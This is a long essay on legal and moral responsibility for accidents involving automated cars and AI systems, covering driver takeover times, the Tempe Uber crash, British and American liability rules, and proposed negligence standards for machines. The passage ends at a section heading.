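The NTSB recorded that about 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted Vasquez that its software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. At the speed the car was travelling when it approached Herzberg, it would cover about 59 metres in three seconds. The alert just before the impact came when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. Vasquez failed to notice the hazard by herself, but she had responded promptly to the earlier alert, and a similar one three or four seconds before the crash might have saved Herzberg.

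Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control from an automated car. In "Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles" (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when there was no emergency. Their times ranged from about 2 seconds to about 26. "Determinants of take-over time from automated driving" (2019), by Bo Zhang and colleagues, combined 129 studies. The average times in those studies ranged from under one second to nearly 20, with an overall mean of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a phone or tablet.

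At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 84 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 800 metres in 26. A company that based its cars' warning time on the average would leave many drivers too little time. The experiments probably also underestimate how long real drivers take. Participants know that they are in a study of automated driving, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who had already been through one takeover in an experiment were quicker at the next, whereas a commuter may go for months without one.

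These times usually end when the driver first steers or brakes, but regaining full control can take longer. In another simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably again. A driver who grabs the wheel after three seconds has formally taken over, but may not yet be fit to handle the problem that triggered the takeover request.

### The moral crumple zone

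In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people in Vasquez's position, the human operators of automated systems, can absorb blame and so protect the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The public and the courts hold the nearest person responsible even though that person had little control over what the machine did. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, where early accounts focused more on operators' mistakes than on the confusing systems they were using.

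Tempe fits the pattern in one respect, because Vasquez was the only person prosecuted. She had not chosen to delay braking by one second or to remove the second operator. Htin adds that her distraction was itself a symptom of having nothing to do, since an idle brain looks for stimulation.

But some operators deserve blame, and Vasquez is a difficult example for Elish's side. She had three weeks of training, which covered people crossing away from crosswalks. She knew that the software was unfinished, and she could stop the car at any moment. Training and effort can't reliably keep someone's mind from wandering after half an hour of empty road, but an operator can choose not to put on a television show before setting off. Although Uber should have expected boredom to lead some operators to do this, they would still be doing it by choice.

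The crumple zone idea is more convincing as a complaint about how blame is divided than as a defence of the operator. Vasquez's carelessness did not reduce Uber's, and charging both would have been easier to justify. The less an operator could have done, the harder it is to justify blaming her. A worker who has had no reason to be watching and receives an alert 0.2 seconds before a collision has no real chance to prevent it.

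### A period in which the human cannot be at fault

Lawmakers could settle in advance who is responsible at each moment. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, the engineer who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco power cut, have proposed a state law that would do so. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) distinguishes four modes of operation. In conventional mode a person drives. In supervisory mode the software drives while a person watches, and in autonomous mode nobody has to watch. The fourth mode, testing, makes sense as a separate category because an employee trying out unfinished software is in a different position from a customer.

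The modes matter most when control is passing from one driver to the other. Koopman and Widen (2023), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, propose that for part of the takeover period the human could not be guilty of contributory negligence, meaning carelessness of their own that contributed to the harm. Suppose a woman is reading a book while her car drives itself at 70 miles an hour. The car signals her to take over, and six seconds later, before she has touched the wheel, it hits a stationary lorry. If the protected period is ten seconds, her failure to react sooner would not count as contributory negligence.

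Supervisory mode is the hard part, because the person shares responsibility from the start. Koopman's blog, Safe Autonomy (2023), warns that this mode needs special care to keep the person from becoming a moral crumple zone. He names two key rules. One requires effective monitoring of the driver, and the other requires the person to intervene when they could reasonably be expected to know that they should. By these rules, Uber's monitoring was poor, and Vasquez could not have relied on the absence of an alert if an attentive supervisor would have seen Herzberg.

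Widen and Koopman also want to stop companies from using the complexity of these interactions to avoid liability. If the software drives in a way that would be negligent in a person, they think the victim should be able to recover damages, which amounts to an attributed duty. Their proposal seems right to place responsibility for a late request on the side that decides when to make it. But any fixed period short enough to be useful on a motorway will be too short for some of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment.

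Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, describe an automated car that runs a red light and kills someone without requesting a takeover. They argue that existing American law does not adequately address who, if anyone, has committed a crime in such a case.

### The user-in-charge in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out what is expected of the person in the driver's seat of a car that the government has authorised as self-driving. While the car is driving itself, that person is a "user-in-charge" and is not guilty of any offence arising from how it drives, such as running a red light. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

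A car can issue a "transition demand" for the user-in-charge to take over. Her immunity lasts until she takes control or the time allowed for the transition runs out, and the car is supposed to keep driving safely until then. The woman with the book would therefore have committed no driving offence in the six seconds before the collision if the transition period was longer than that. If she ignored the demand until the period ended, she could be prosecuted for what happened next.

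This works because of the condition for authorisation. According to The Next Web (2022), the Law Commission, whose proposals led to the Act, said that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe when nobody is monitoring the road or the car. A company therefore could not get authorisation for a car like Uber's, which depended on a person to notice emergencies, so Vasquez would have had no immunity.

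The Act's main limitation is that it protects people who no longer have to supervise but leaves those who do with the ordinary responsibilities of a driver, even though the research on attention suggests that supervising is the unreasonable job. The immunity also covers only criminal offences. British law handles compensation for victims separately, mainly through insurers.

### Benavides v. Tesla

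American juries can divide responsibility after an accident. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, at 62 miles an hour with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

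McGee settled with the plaintiffs. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67%. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla owes compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages shared between them. More than 80% of what Tesla owes is punishment for its own conduct, so the total is a poor measure of how the jury divided the blame for the crash.

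The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Tesla blames the crash on the recklessness of the driver, McGee, and denies that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs respond that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal appeared to be undecided in late 2026.

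The association has a point if McGee would have reached for his phone in any car, as plenty of drivers do, but the family has the better argument if he did so because he believed Autopilot would stop for him. A company that encourages people to trust a system can hardly expect them to supervise it as if they distrusted it. The jury's percentages allow for some truth in both accounts, unlike a fixed takeover period or all-or-nothing immunity.

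The drawback is uncertainty. More than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, and another jury might have chosen 10% or 60%. A driver deciding whether to look away, or an engineer deciding how long a warning should last, learns little from the 33% figure. Fixed rules are better for the seconds around a takeover, because everyone needs to know in advance who is driving. Juries are better suited to judging a company's advertising or an operator's decision to watch a television show, since such conduct varies too much for a rule to cover.

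### Requiring the capacity to oversee

All three approaches divide responsibility between a person and a company. Htin objects to an earlier step, in which lawmakers often require a human overseer without asking whether anyone could do the job. He cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems. In his view, a regulator who demands a task that people cannot reliably perform in effect demands a breach of duty.

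He builds his alternative on the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use to decide what care was reasonable. A party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose an alarm for operators who look away costs $500 per car each year and lowers the annual chance of a death by one in 10,000. If a court values the loss at $10 million, the alarm prevents $1,000 of expected harm for $500, and a company that leaves it out is negligent. The formula does not work when the supposed precaution is human vigilance that no one can supply. Htin gives the example of a doctor who has to check an AI system's diagnosis, where the burden of checking properly is practically infinite because the system relies on patterns in an image that people cannot see.

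He would therefore replace vigilance with duties that a court can verify. The company that deploys a system would have to design the work around human abilities, for instance by showing operators when the system is unsure and training them on its failures as well as its normal operation. The developer would have to show that the system is robust. After an unexplained harm, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised process for managing risk. Both would have to monitor the system in use and report failures.

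The duty on deployers is the most persuasive part of Htin's proposal, because it addresses what went wrong in Tempe. For the developer's duty, Htin would let compliance with any widely recognised standard count as initial evidence of reasonable care. A company could then come to treat its paperwork as proof of safety, much as companies now treat the presence of a person. A court would do better to ask for measurements, such as how often operators notice failures the company has staged and how long they take to respond.

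Uber's changes after the crash suggest what capacity involves. Uber put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and removed the one-second delay from its own software, because no training would have let Vasquez stop the car in 0.2 seconds.

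## Whether a machine can owe a duty or deserve blame

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors considered charges against Vasquez and Uber. Nobody considered charging the car, although its software had misjudged Herzberg's path for about four seconds. Most people would say that a car cannot deserve blame because it does not know what it is doing. That answer was good enough for the software of 2018, but some machines can now state a safety rule, apply it and explain why it matters. Anyone who still says that machines cannot deserve blame should specify what they think these machines lack.

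### The argument against a moral duty

The moral case against a literal duty runs like this:

1. Only something that can understand the reasons for a duty can owe it.
2. Only something answerable can owe a duty. Others must be able to ask it to justify what it did, and to hold it to account if it cannot.
3. No present machine both understands such reasons and is answerable for its conduct.
4. So no present machine owes anyone a duty.

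The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the Bolt on Oak Street wronged Oscar Nilsson has to reject at least one of them.

The way we treat young children supports the first premise. When a two-year-old pushes a baby off a sofa, her parents tell her not to, but they are teaching her to have duties rather than holding her to one. By nine she understands that babies get hurt, and it is wrong for her to push one. Similarly, in American tort law, the Restatement treats children under five as incapable of negligence, and for most activities it compares older children with a reasonably careful child of the same age. If duties grow with understanding, a machine would not need an adult's grasp of morality to owe a duty. For example, it might have a duty not to run into people long before it had a duty to be honest with them.

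Having duties is different from mattering morally. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law protects children and people in comas while demanding less of them than of competent adults. Evidence that a machine could suffer would therefore be a reason to treat it well, but would not settle whether it owes anyone a duty of care.

Companies are a weak precedent for holding a machine responsible, because a company reasons through people and a machine has no people in it. A company has no mind of its own, yet people say that it owed its customers a safe product, and they blame it when the product kills someone. The usual reply is that a company understands reasons through its staff. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the legal version of this point, that everything a company does passes through some person who knows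 the rules and can suffer for breaking them. The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further and argues that a company can be responsible in its own right, because its procedures can commit it to judgments that few of its members share. But even the kind of company Pettit describes relies on people to reason.

A system that can state and follow safety rules is a harder case. A delivery robot that runs on a language model might keep a metre away from pedestrians and, when asked why, answer that it is heavy and could knock them over. It can give the reason for the rule, but it may not be acting for that reason. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, between accepting the law as a standard for one's own conduct and merely wanting to avoid punishment. To tell the two apart in a robot, an engineer could watch whether it gives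 a toddler more room on an icy slope, where a metre is too little, and whether it still does so when it has no sign that anyone is checking.

The software in the Bolt would fail at once because it had no reasons to give. Language models do much better. O'Keefe and colleagues judge that the leading ones can already reason about laws in ordinary language "with some reliability". A sceptic can reply that these models were trained on vast amounts of text in which people give reasons, so they would produce the right words whether or not they understood them. That reply weakens each time a machine acts sensibly in a situation that nobody wrote about. Eventually the sceptic has to claim that understanding requires consciousness, which philosophers dispute.

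The premise about answerability is harder to refute. According to Blycha and colleagues, the law normally changes conduct because an adult learns a rule, acts, bears the consequences and remembers them. With a small child, a parent bears some of the consequences and corrects the child on the spot. When an AI agent (software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps) does harm, the consequences fall on some person or company. The agent has no body to imprison, no assets of its own and, as far as anyone knows, no fear or shame. Blycha and colleagues conclude that punishment after the event "has no demonstrated effect" on what the agent does next.

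Retraining a machine is like repairing faulty brakes, though it may change the machine more reliably than prison changes people. Holding someone to account is different because it assumes that she has something to lose and can see why she deserves to lose it. It also matters to the person she hurt, who may want an apology, and an apology means little from something with nothing at stake.

So the argument succeeds for driverless cars and delivery robots. For the most capable AI agents, it now depends mostly on answerability, and on the view that answerability requires more than being able to explain oneself.

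### Hooker's household robot

Hooker comes close to rejecting that view in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), a version of which he later published with Tae Wan Kim. On his theory, a being is an agent if people can explain its behaviour both mechanically, through its biology or circuits, and by the reasons it had. A mosquito's bite has only a mechanical explanation. So does a hiccup, but the person hiccuping is still an agent because she can hold her breath to stop it and give her reason for doing so.

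Hooker's main example is a robot that does the housework. One day it leaves the dishes. When its owner asks why, it says that its mechanic found its joints were beginning to rust and told it to stay away from water. If the owner can routinely talk to the robot like this, Hooker thinks she can rationally regard it as an agent, even if it has no feelings and she could predict everything it does from its program.

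Hooker derives obligations from agency alone. If a reason justifies an action for one agent, it must justify the same action for anyone to whom the reason applies. Someone who lies because it is convenient must therefore accept that everyone may lie for convenience. But then nobody would believe the lies, and lying would achieve nothing. This makes the liar's reasons incoherent, so on Hooker's account they don't explain the lie, and it does not count as a free action. A truly autonomous machine acts only on coherent reasons, so Hooker concludes that it is necessarily ethical. Such a robot and its owner have obligations to each other, so it must not wreck her furniture and she must not throw it away just because she wants a new one.

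This theory deals better with deliberate wrongs than with careless ones. If a robot rushes past frail patients to save time, Hooker can test whether its reason is coherent. If a robot mistakes a child for a shadow and drives on, its reasons are coherent but its belief is false. Many of the failures a duty of care is meant to prevent are of the second kind. Hooker could reply that an agent also needs coherent reasons for looking no more carefully than it did, but few machines choose how carefully to look.

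The robot's status also depends partly on its owner. Hooker doubts that anyone has to regard a machine as an agent, but argues that people who choose to treat it as one take on the obligations that follow. This may be a fair account of what the owner owes the robot, but it is a poor basis for deciding what the robot owes a stranger on the pavement, who never chose to treat it as an agent.

Hooker does not want to blame machines either. He thinks that physical and social causes determine everything any agent does, so he sees no point in asking whether the robot or its designer is "responsible" when something goes wrong. He would instead ask which incentives work, and he accepts that it may help to make designers pay even when they took every precaution. On his view, a machine could have obligations while its makers paid for the damage.

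### Companies and ships

Legislators can impose legal duties on things that have no conscience, as they have long done with companies. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the House of Lords confirmed that a registered company is a separate legal person from its shareholders. A company can owe a duty of care and pay damages from its own funds, whether or not it can feel remorse.

Ships are a closer comparison because they are objects. In a claim *in rem*, meaning against a thing, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it did in a collision. In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court held a steamship liable for a collision that was its pilot's fault, even though New York law had forced the ship to take him on. The ship was good security for the debt because it was valuable and in port, and nobody expected liability to change how it behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues note that such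 claims are really about the relations between people and the thing. A delivery robot worth $5,000 would also be poor security for the cost of a broken hip.

Roman law offers an even closer parallel, though a much uglier one. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe how a slave, who was not a legal person, could trade with a fund called a *peculium*. The master was generally liable for those dealings only up to the value of the fund, unless he had ordered them. Slavery is the only historical case O'Keefe and colleagues know of in which the law gave someone duties but no rights, and they reject it as a model. But the fund can be separated from slavery, and a legislator could require every robot to come with one.

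### Electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would themselves be responsible for making good any damage they caused. It also suggested compulsory insurance and compensation funds.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected the same year in "Of, for, and by the people: the legal lacuna of synthetic persons". They accepted that lawmakers could create such persons, since legal personality is a human invention, but they worried that the people behind a robot would use it as a shield. A victim would have a claim against a machine that could neither pay nor suffer punishment, while the company that built it and profited from it would escape liability.

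Electronic personhood could let a robotaxi operator limit its liability by making each car a separate legal person. New York's highest court considered a similar arrangement of taxi companies in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), after a cab ran down a pedestrian. The cab belonged to a company that owned two cabs and carried the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance on each. According to the complaint, William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies. The court held that the complaint, as it stood, did not justify making Carlton pay personally.

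Supporters could answer that the law should require each robot to hold a large enough fund or insurance policy. That would protect victims, but the protection would come from the insurance, and the law can require a robot's owner to buy insurance without calling the robot a person.

The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against giving AI personhood, as Mukherjee and Chang record. But the question has come back in a discussion paper, *AI and the Law* (2025), from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. The paper ends by asking whether AI should have separate legal personality, but makes no proposals. According to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025), the Law Commission thinks current systems may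 not be "sufficiently advanced to warrant this reform option", but that progress is fast enough to justify discussing it now.

According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, legal personality could fill gaps in liability and responsibility. It might also encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, but Bryson, Diamantis and Grant would call that second benefit the main argument against the idea. The Legal Futures article also recognises the need for a way to identify each AI person and a way to punish one that committed a crime. Nobody has a convincing proposal for the punishment, for the reasons Blycha and colleagues give.

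### Legal duties without personality

O'Keefe and colleagues avoid the shield problem by separating a legal person's duties from its rights. They propose making AI agents "legal actors", meaning that the law would attribute actions to them and impose duties on them without giving them rights or property. This would apply only to systems that can reason about the law and change their behaviour accordingly. When someone stabs a person, O'Keefe and colleagues write, we blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to. They mainly have in mind future agents that match human experts at anything a person can do on a computer, and they are most concerned with high-stakes uses such as government.

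In this proposal, a machine's legal duty mostly gives people a standard to apply, since the machine itself cannot pay or go to prison. Developers would have to design agents that refuse illegal orders, and regulators could test the design by asking whether the agent's conduct would break the law. Without such a duty, a company could replace an employee who is bound by the law with software that is not. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's warning that nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who staffs a start-up with AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. Their actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever legal status the agents have.

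Critics object that most legal duties depend on a state of mind, such as intent, which machines may lack. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may largely be a disposition to pursue some end and avoid whatever would frustrate it, and a machine can have that. If that argument fails, they would let courts attribute mental states in whichever way best protects the public. The objection matters less for a duty of care. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, stresses that tort law judges outward conduct against an objective standard, not character. Courts do sometimes need to know what a driver had noticed, but a self-driving car's logs can provide better evidence of that than most drivers can.

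*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes that deep learning does not produce code in the conventional sense, so engineers cannot write a law into a model and rely on the model to obey it. This would defeat a plan to make illegal acts technically impossible. It is a weaker objection to the view of O'Keefe and colleagues, who expect AI agents to read laws as lawyers do, without the laws being translated into code. Still, if makers cannot guarantee that an agent will keep its duties, they themselves have a duty to at least find out how often it breaks them.

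Others leave the machine with no duty of its own:

- Huberman calls autonomous machines "pure legal agents" without personality. If a machine's conduct falls short, the person or company that deployed it is vicariously liable. This is an attributed duty.
- Mukherjee and Chang would use the machine's behaviour as evidence about people. They treat its pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight and its safety features as a stand-in for the standard of care, and then trace each of these back to the people who shaped it.
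- Blycha and colleagues would enter each AI agent in a public register as a legal object tied to a responsible person or company. Before every significant act, software would check the agent's authority and the applicable law, and then allow the act, block it or refer it elsewhere, for example to a person.

The last two are versions of the human duty. Blycha and colleagues find support in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own misleading statements to a customer, but the Canadian tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible.

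Of these schemes, only the one from O'Keefe and colleagues puts a duty on the machine, and it too relies on people to make that duty effective. When a robot injures someone, I expect little practical difference between their approach and Huberman's. Their proposal adds more where no injured person is likely to sue, for instance when a government's AI agent carries out an unlawful order.

### The responsibility gap

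All these schemes send responsibility back to people, which is only fair if the people deserve it. Andreas Matthias argued in "The responsibility gap" (2004) that sometimes nobody does. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, quote his claim that with some learning machines "no one has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. They explain the gap through two conditions for blame, which go back to Aristotle:

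- **Control:** the person had enough control over the action for it to reflect what she intended or wanted.
- **Knowledge:** she understood what she was doing and its likely consequences.

Machine learning weakens engineers' control over what a system does and their understanding of why it does it. Burton and colleagues describe a vision system that gives an 83% probability that part of an image contains a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks identical to a person, it gives 26% and rates a road sign as more likely. The engineers did not intend this and would struggle to explain it even afterwards. They also could not have written down in advance everything a car should do in a city. The gap in responsibility is narrower when a machine only advises. In another example, software recommends treatment for sepsis and a doctor makes the final decision, although a busy doctor may stop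 questioning the recommendations.

One reply, which Burton and colleagues accept, is that ignorance excuses people only if they were not careless in remaining ignorant. Uber's engineers did not know that their software would lose track of Elaine Herzberg, but anyone who has driven in a city knows that people cross the street outside crosswalks. This reply closes many supposed gaps in responsibility, including the one at Tempe, but not those where a careful investigation would have failed to reveal the danger.

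Another reply is that a person controlled the decision to deploy the machine. In a legal version of this argument, Blycha and colleagues hold, like Choi, that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and they conclude that a machine's unpredictability is part of the risk and cannot be an excuse. Similarly, someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is not excused because she did not know which child it would bite.

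Matthias had in effect anticipated this reply when he wrote that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the gap. The reply does show that somebody has to justify the decision to deploy, but a justified decision can still end badly. A health service that offers a vaccine knows that a few people will react severely, and it does not deserve blame for those reactions if the benefits are large and it has been honest about the risk. The same is true of a hospital or a taxi company that uses a machine after weighing its risks properly.

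People can already cause harm without being to blame, as when a healthy driver has a heart attack at the wheel. Matthias's gap is more troubling because companies can widen it by choosing systems they do not understand. Burton and colleagues suggest narrowing it at the design stage with the philosopher John Rawls's method of "reflective equilibrium". A team with technical, practical and legal knowledge would consider borderline cases, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. They would compare their judgments with their principles and with what is technically possible, and revise each until they fit together. The car's behaviour in those cases would then reflect a decision that people had made and could defend. The method cannot cover cases that the team does not think of or find through simulation.

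### Meaningful human control

In "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for human control over an autonomous machine that nobody is operating. The *tracking* condition is that the machine responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to relevant facts about its surroundings. The *tracing* condition is that its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

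Neither condition requires anyone to watch. An ordinary lift meets both without an attendant, because its doors reopen when someone is in the way and an engineer who understands it has certified it. Uber's car had a person at the wheel but still failed the tracking condition, because its software did not respond properly to a woman crossing the road, which everyone at Uber would have considered a reason to brake. The theory therefore fits supervision as needed better than the common demand for a "human in the loop" does. It also offers some protection against the moral crumple zone, because the person an outcome is traced to must understand the machine, not just be nearest to it.

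The tracing condition may be impossible to meet for a machine that learns, if nobody understands well enough what the machine can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would then have to conclude that it is not under meaningful human control. That is a reason not to deploy it, but it does not identify anyone to blame if a company deploys it anyway and was not careless. Their conditions are more useful before an accident than after one, because a company could name the responsible person in advance and check what she knows.

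### A broken ankle that no test predicted

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry linen at night. Nobody watches it, and it calls a porter when its software has low confidence in a classification. Its makers have tested it with people who are walking, kneeling and lying down, in all kinds of clothing and under faulty lamps. One night a patient in a striped gown sits down on the floor beneath a lamp that flickers at a particular rate. The combination makes the software classify her, with high confidence, as a pattern on the floor, so the robot doesn't call a porter. Its bumper stops it only after it has broken her ankle.

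Suppose also that the error happens once in 50 million encounters with people. The makers would have needed about 150 million realistic test encounters (roughly three divided by the error rate) to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. No other reasonable precaution would have prevented the injury, and both the makers and the hospital were honest about the remaining risk.

| Position | Did the robot do wrong? | What about the people? |
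|---|---|---|
| The argument from understanding and answerability | No, it owed her nothing | Leaves this open |
| Hooker | No, its reasons were coherent and its belief was false | Make the designers pay if that is a useful incentive |
| Electronic personality | Yes, if the law expects it to match a careful porter | The robot pays, up to the value of its fund or insurance |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | No, it cannot reason about law, so it is not a legal actor | Liable only under their own duties |
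| Huberman | A court can treat it as a wrongdoer, since a careful porter would have seen her | The hospital answers for it as the deployer |
| Human duty | No | Nobody was careless, so nobody breached a duty |
| Matthias | No | Nobody had the control or knowledge that blame requires |
| Deployment as a controlled act | No | The hospital must justify using the robot, and here it can |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | It failed to track the reason to stop | Someone is answerable if she understood the robot and its remaining risk |

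Matthias is right about this case. The robot cannot deserve blame, and it would be unfair to blame people who did everything anyone could reasonably ask. But the example depends on many favourable assumptions. Few companies could show that they had tested so widely, taken every reasonable precaution and disclosed what they did not know. A company that claims to be in a responsibility gap should have to prove all three.

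The gap also closes quickly, because the makers can read the robot's log by the next morning. Every other robot in the fleet runs the same software and would make the same mistake in the same corridor, whereas one porter overlooking a patient is little evidence that other porters would. If a second patient is hurt in the same way a month later, and the makers have neither warned hospitals nor changed the software, they deserve the blame because they had both the knowledge and the control to prevent it.

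## How careful the machine must be

The linen robot that broke a patient's ankle seems careless compared with an attentive porter, who would have seen her on the floor. It might still seem careful compared with hospital porters overall, if they injure more patients than the robots do. Anyone who accepts the attributed duty must choose a comparison before a court can apply it. Three academic proposals and a British statute each use a different one. Waymo's cars are a good test of these standards because they crash much less often than human drivers but have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses.

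### The computer driver

*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes that American states recognise a "computer driver", a legal name for the equipment that drives an automated car. The computer driver would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would pay for any breach. After a crash, a court would compare the car's driving with that of an attentive, unimpaired person in the same traffic. *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) applies this comparison to each crash separately. The manufacturer would be liable for the car's driving only if the car did less to reduce the risk than that person would have done, and an excellent record for the fleet as a whole would not remove that liability.

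One practical reason for this is that juries have long experience of judging driving, whereas a claimant who alleges a software defect needs expert witnesses, who can cost more than a minor injury claim is worth. Under Widen and Koopman's test, the investigators' view that an attentive driver would probably have avoided Elaine Herzberg, or at least hit her less hard, would nearly be enough to prove a breach, and nobody would have to explain the software's errors to a jury. Widen and Koopman also distrust overall crash statistics as a test of safety, because the numbers come too late to guide the decision to deploy and can hide a shift of risk onto vulnerable people.

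The test could also work outside traffic. Rane (2024) argues in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that developers of AI systems in general could use the reasonable person standard as a guide, since American courts already use it to judge the human behaviour that these systems imitate.

Requiring a car to drive as carefully as an attentive human is stricter than it sounds, because no real driver is attentive all the time. But the standard is lenient towards a car whose sensors can detect what a person would miss, such as a motorcycle in a blind spot.

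### Abbott's reasonable computer

Abbott argues that the law discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. When a person injures someone, the victim usually has to prove negligence, but when a machine causes the same injury, its supplier is likely to be strictly liable. Suppose that human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, 50 of them through carelessness, and that robotaxis covering the same miles would injure 60. The drivers would be liable for 50 injuries and the robotaxi company for all 60, even though its cars would injure 40 fewer people.

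*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) proposes that a supplier should be liable only for negligence if it can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person. The court would examine what the machine did rather than how engineers designed it, and the supplier would still pay damages if the machine had acted carelessly. Abbott's argument is somewhat weaker now because, as Choi observes, American judges decide most product liability cases by asking what was reasonable. Product liability claims therefore differ less from negligence claims than his argument requires.

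His second, more radical proposal is that courts should judge people against machines once machines are safer than people and practical to use instead. A woman who drives herself to work and hits a child who ran out from behind a van could be liable because a computer would have stopped in time, even if no human could have. Abbott points out that the law already disregards personal limitations. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that courts make no allowance for someone who is naturally "hasty and awkward", and everyone is hasty and awkward compared with a good enough computer. Abbott would still let people drive, but at their own financial risk. Courts would also hold machines to the standard of other machines.

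Much depends on what "practical" means. Someone in central Phoenix who would rather not drive can call a robotaxi, but a farm worker fifty miles away cannot, and it would be unfair to hold him liable for failing to match a machine he could not use. The supplier must also first show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, which is harder than Abbott suggests because nearly all the evidence compares machines with average drivers, a group that includes drunk drivers.

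### Diamantis's combined rate

Diamantis (2025) argues in *Reasonable AI* that comparing machines with people sets too low a standard, since machines ought to outperform people at many tasks. Comparing a machine only with other machines is often impossible because there are too few of them. He would instead call a machine negligent if it caused injury at a higher rate than humans and machines doing the same activity, taken together.

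If *h* is the human injury rate, *m* the machine rate and *s* the share of miles that machines drive, the combined rate is

(1 − s) × h + s × m

Suppose that humans drive 90 million miles and cause 4 injuries per million, while machines drive 10 million and cause 2 per million. Together they cause 380 injuries in 100 million miles, a combined rate of 3.8 per million. A new machine that causes 3.9 injuries per million miles is safer than the average human but negligent under this rule. The limit would fall to 3.0 if machines drove half the miles, and to 2.2 if they drove 90%. Diamantis counts this as an advantage, because the standard would become stricter as machines improved and spread.

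He also says the rule would encourage companies to release all the machines that make people safer overall, and only those. That is true only if a new machine replaces human drivers and existing machines in proportion to how much each group drives. If the machine at 3.9 replaced only human drivers, it would prevent one injury every ten million miles, but its maker would still be liable. If it replaced only existing machines, it would cause 19 more injuries over the same distance.

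The rule also means that a small difference in injury rates can decide whether a company pays for all the injuries its machine causes or none of them. Over ten million miles, a company whose machine injures 3.9 people per million miles pays for all 39 injuries, while a company whose machine injures 3.7 pays for none of its 37. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, a reporter asked Diamantis whether there would be no liability even if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone. He said there would be none if the AI caused fewer accidents than the baseline.

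Small fleets are also hard to judge because they have driven too few miles. If a company's cars injure six people in their first million miles, their true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 per million (a 95% confidence interval). A court could not tell whether the cars were well under the bar of 3.8 or at more than three times that rate.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

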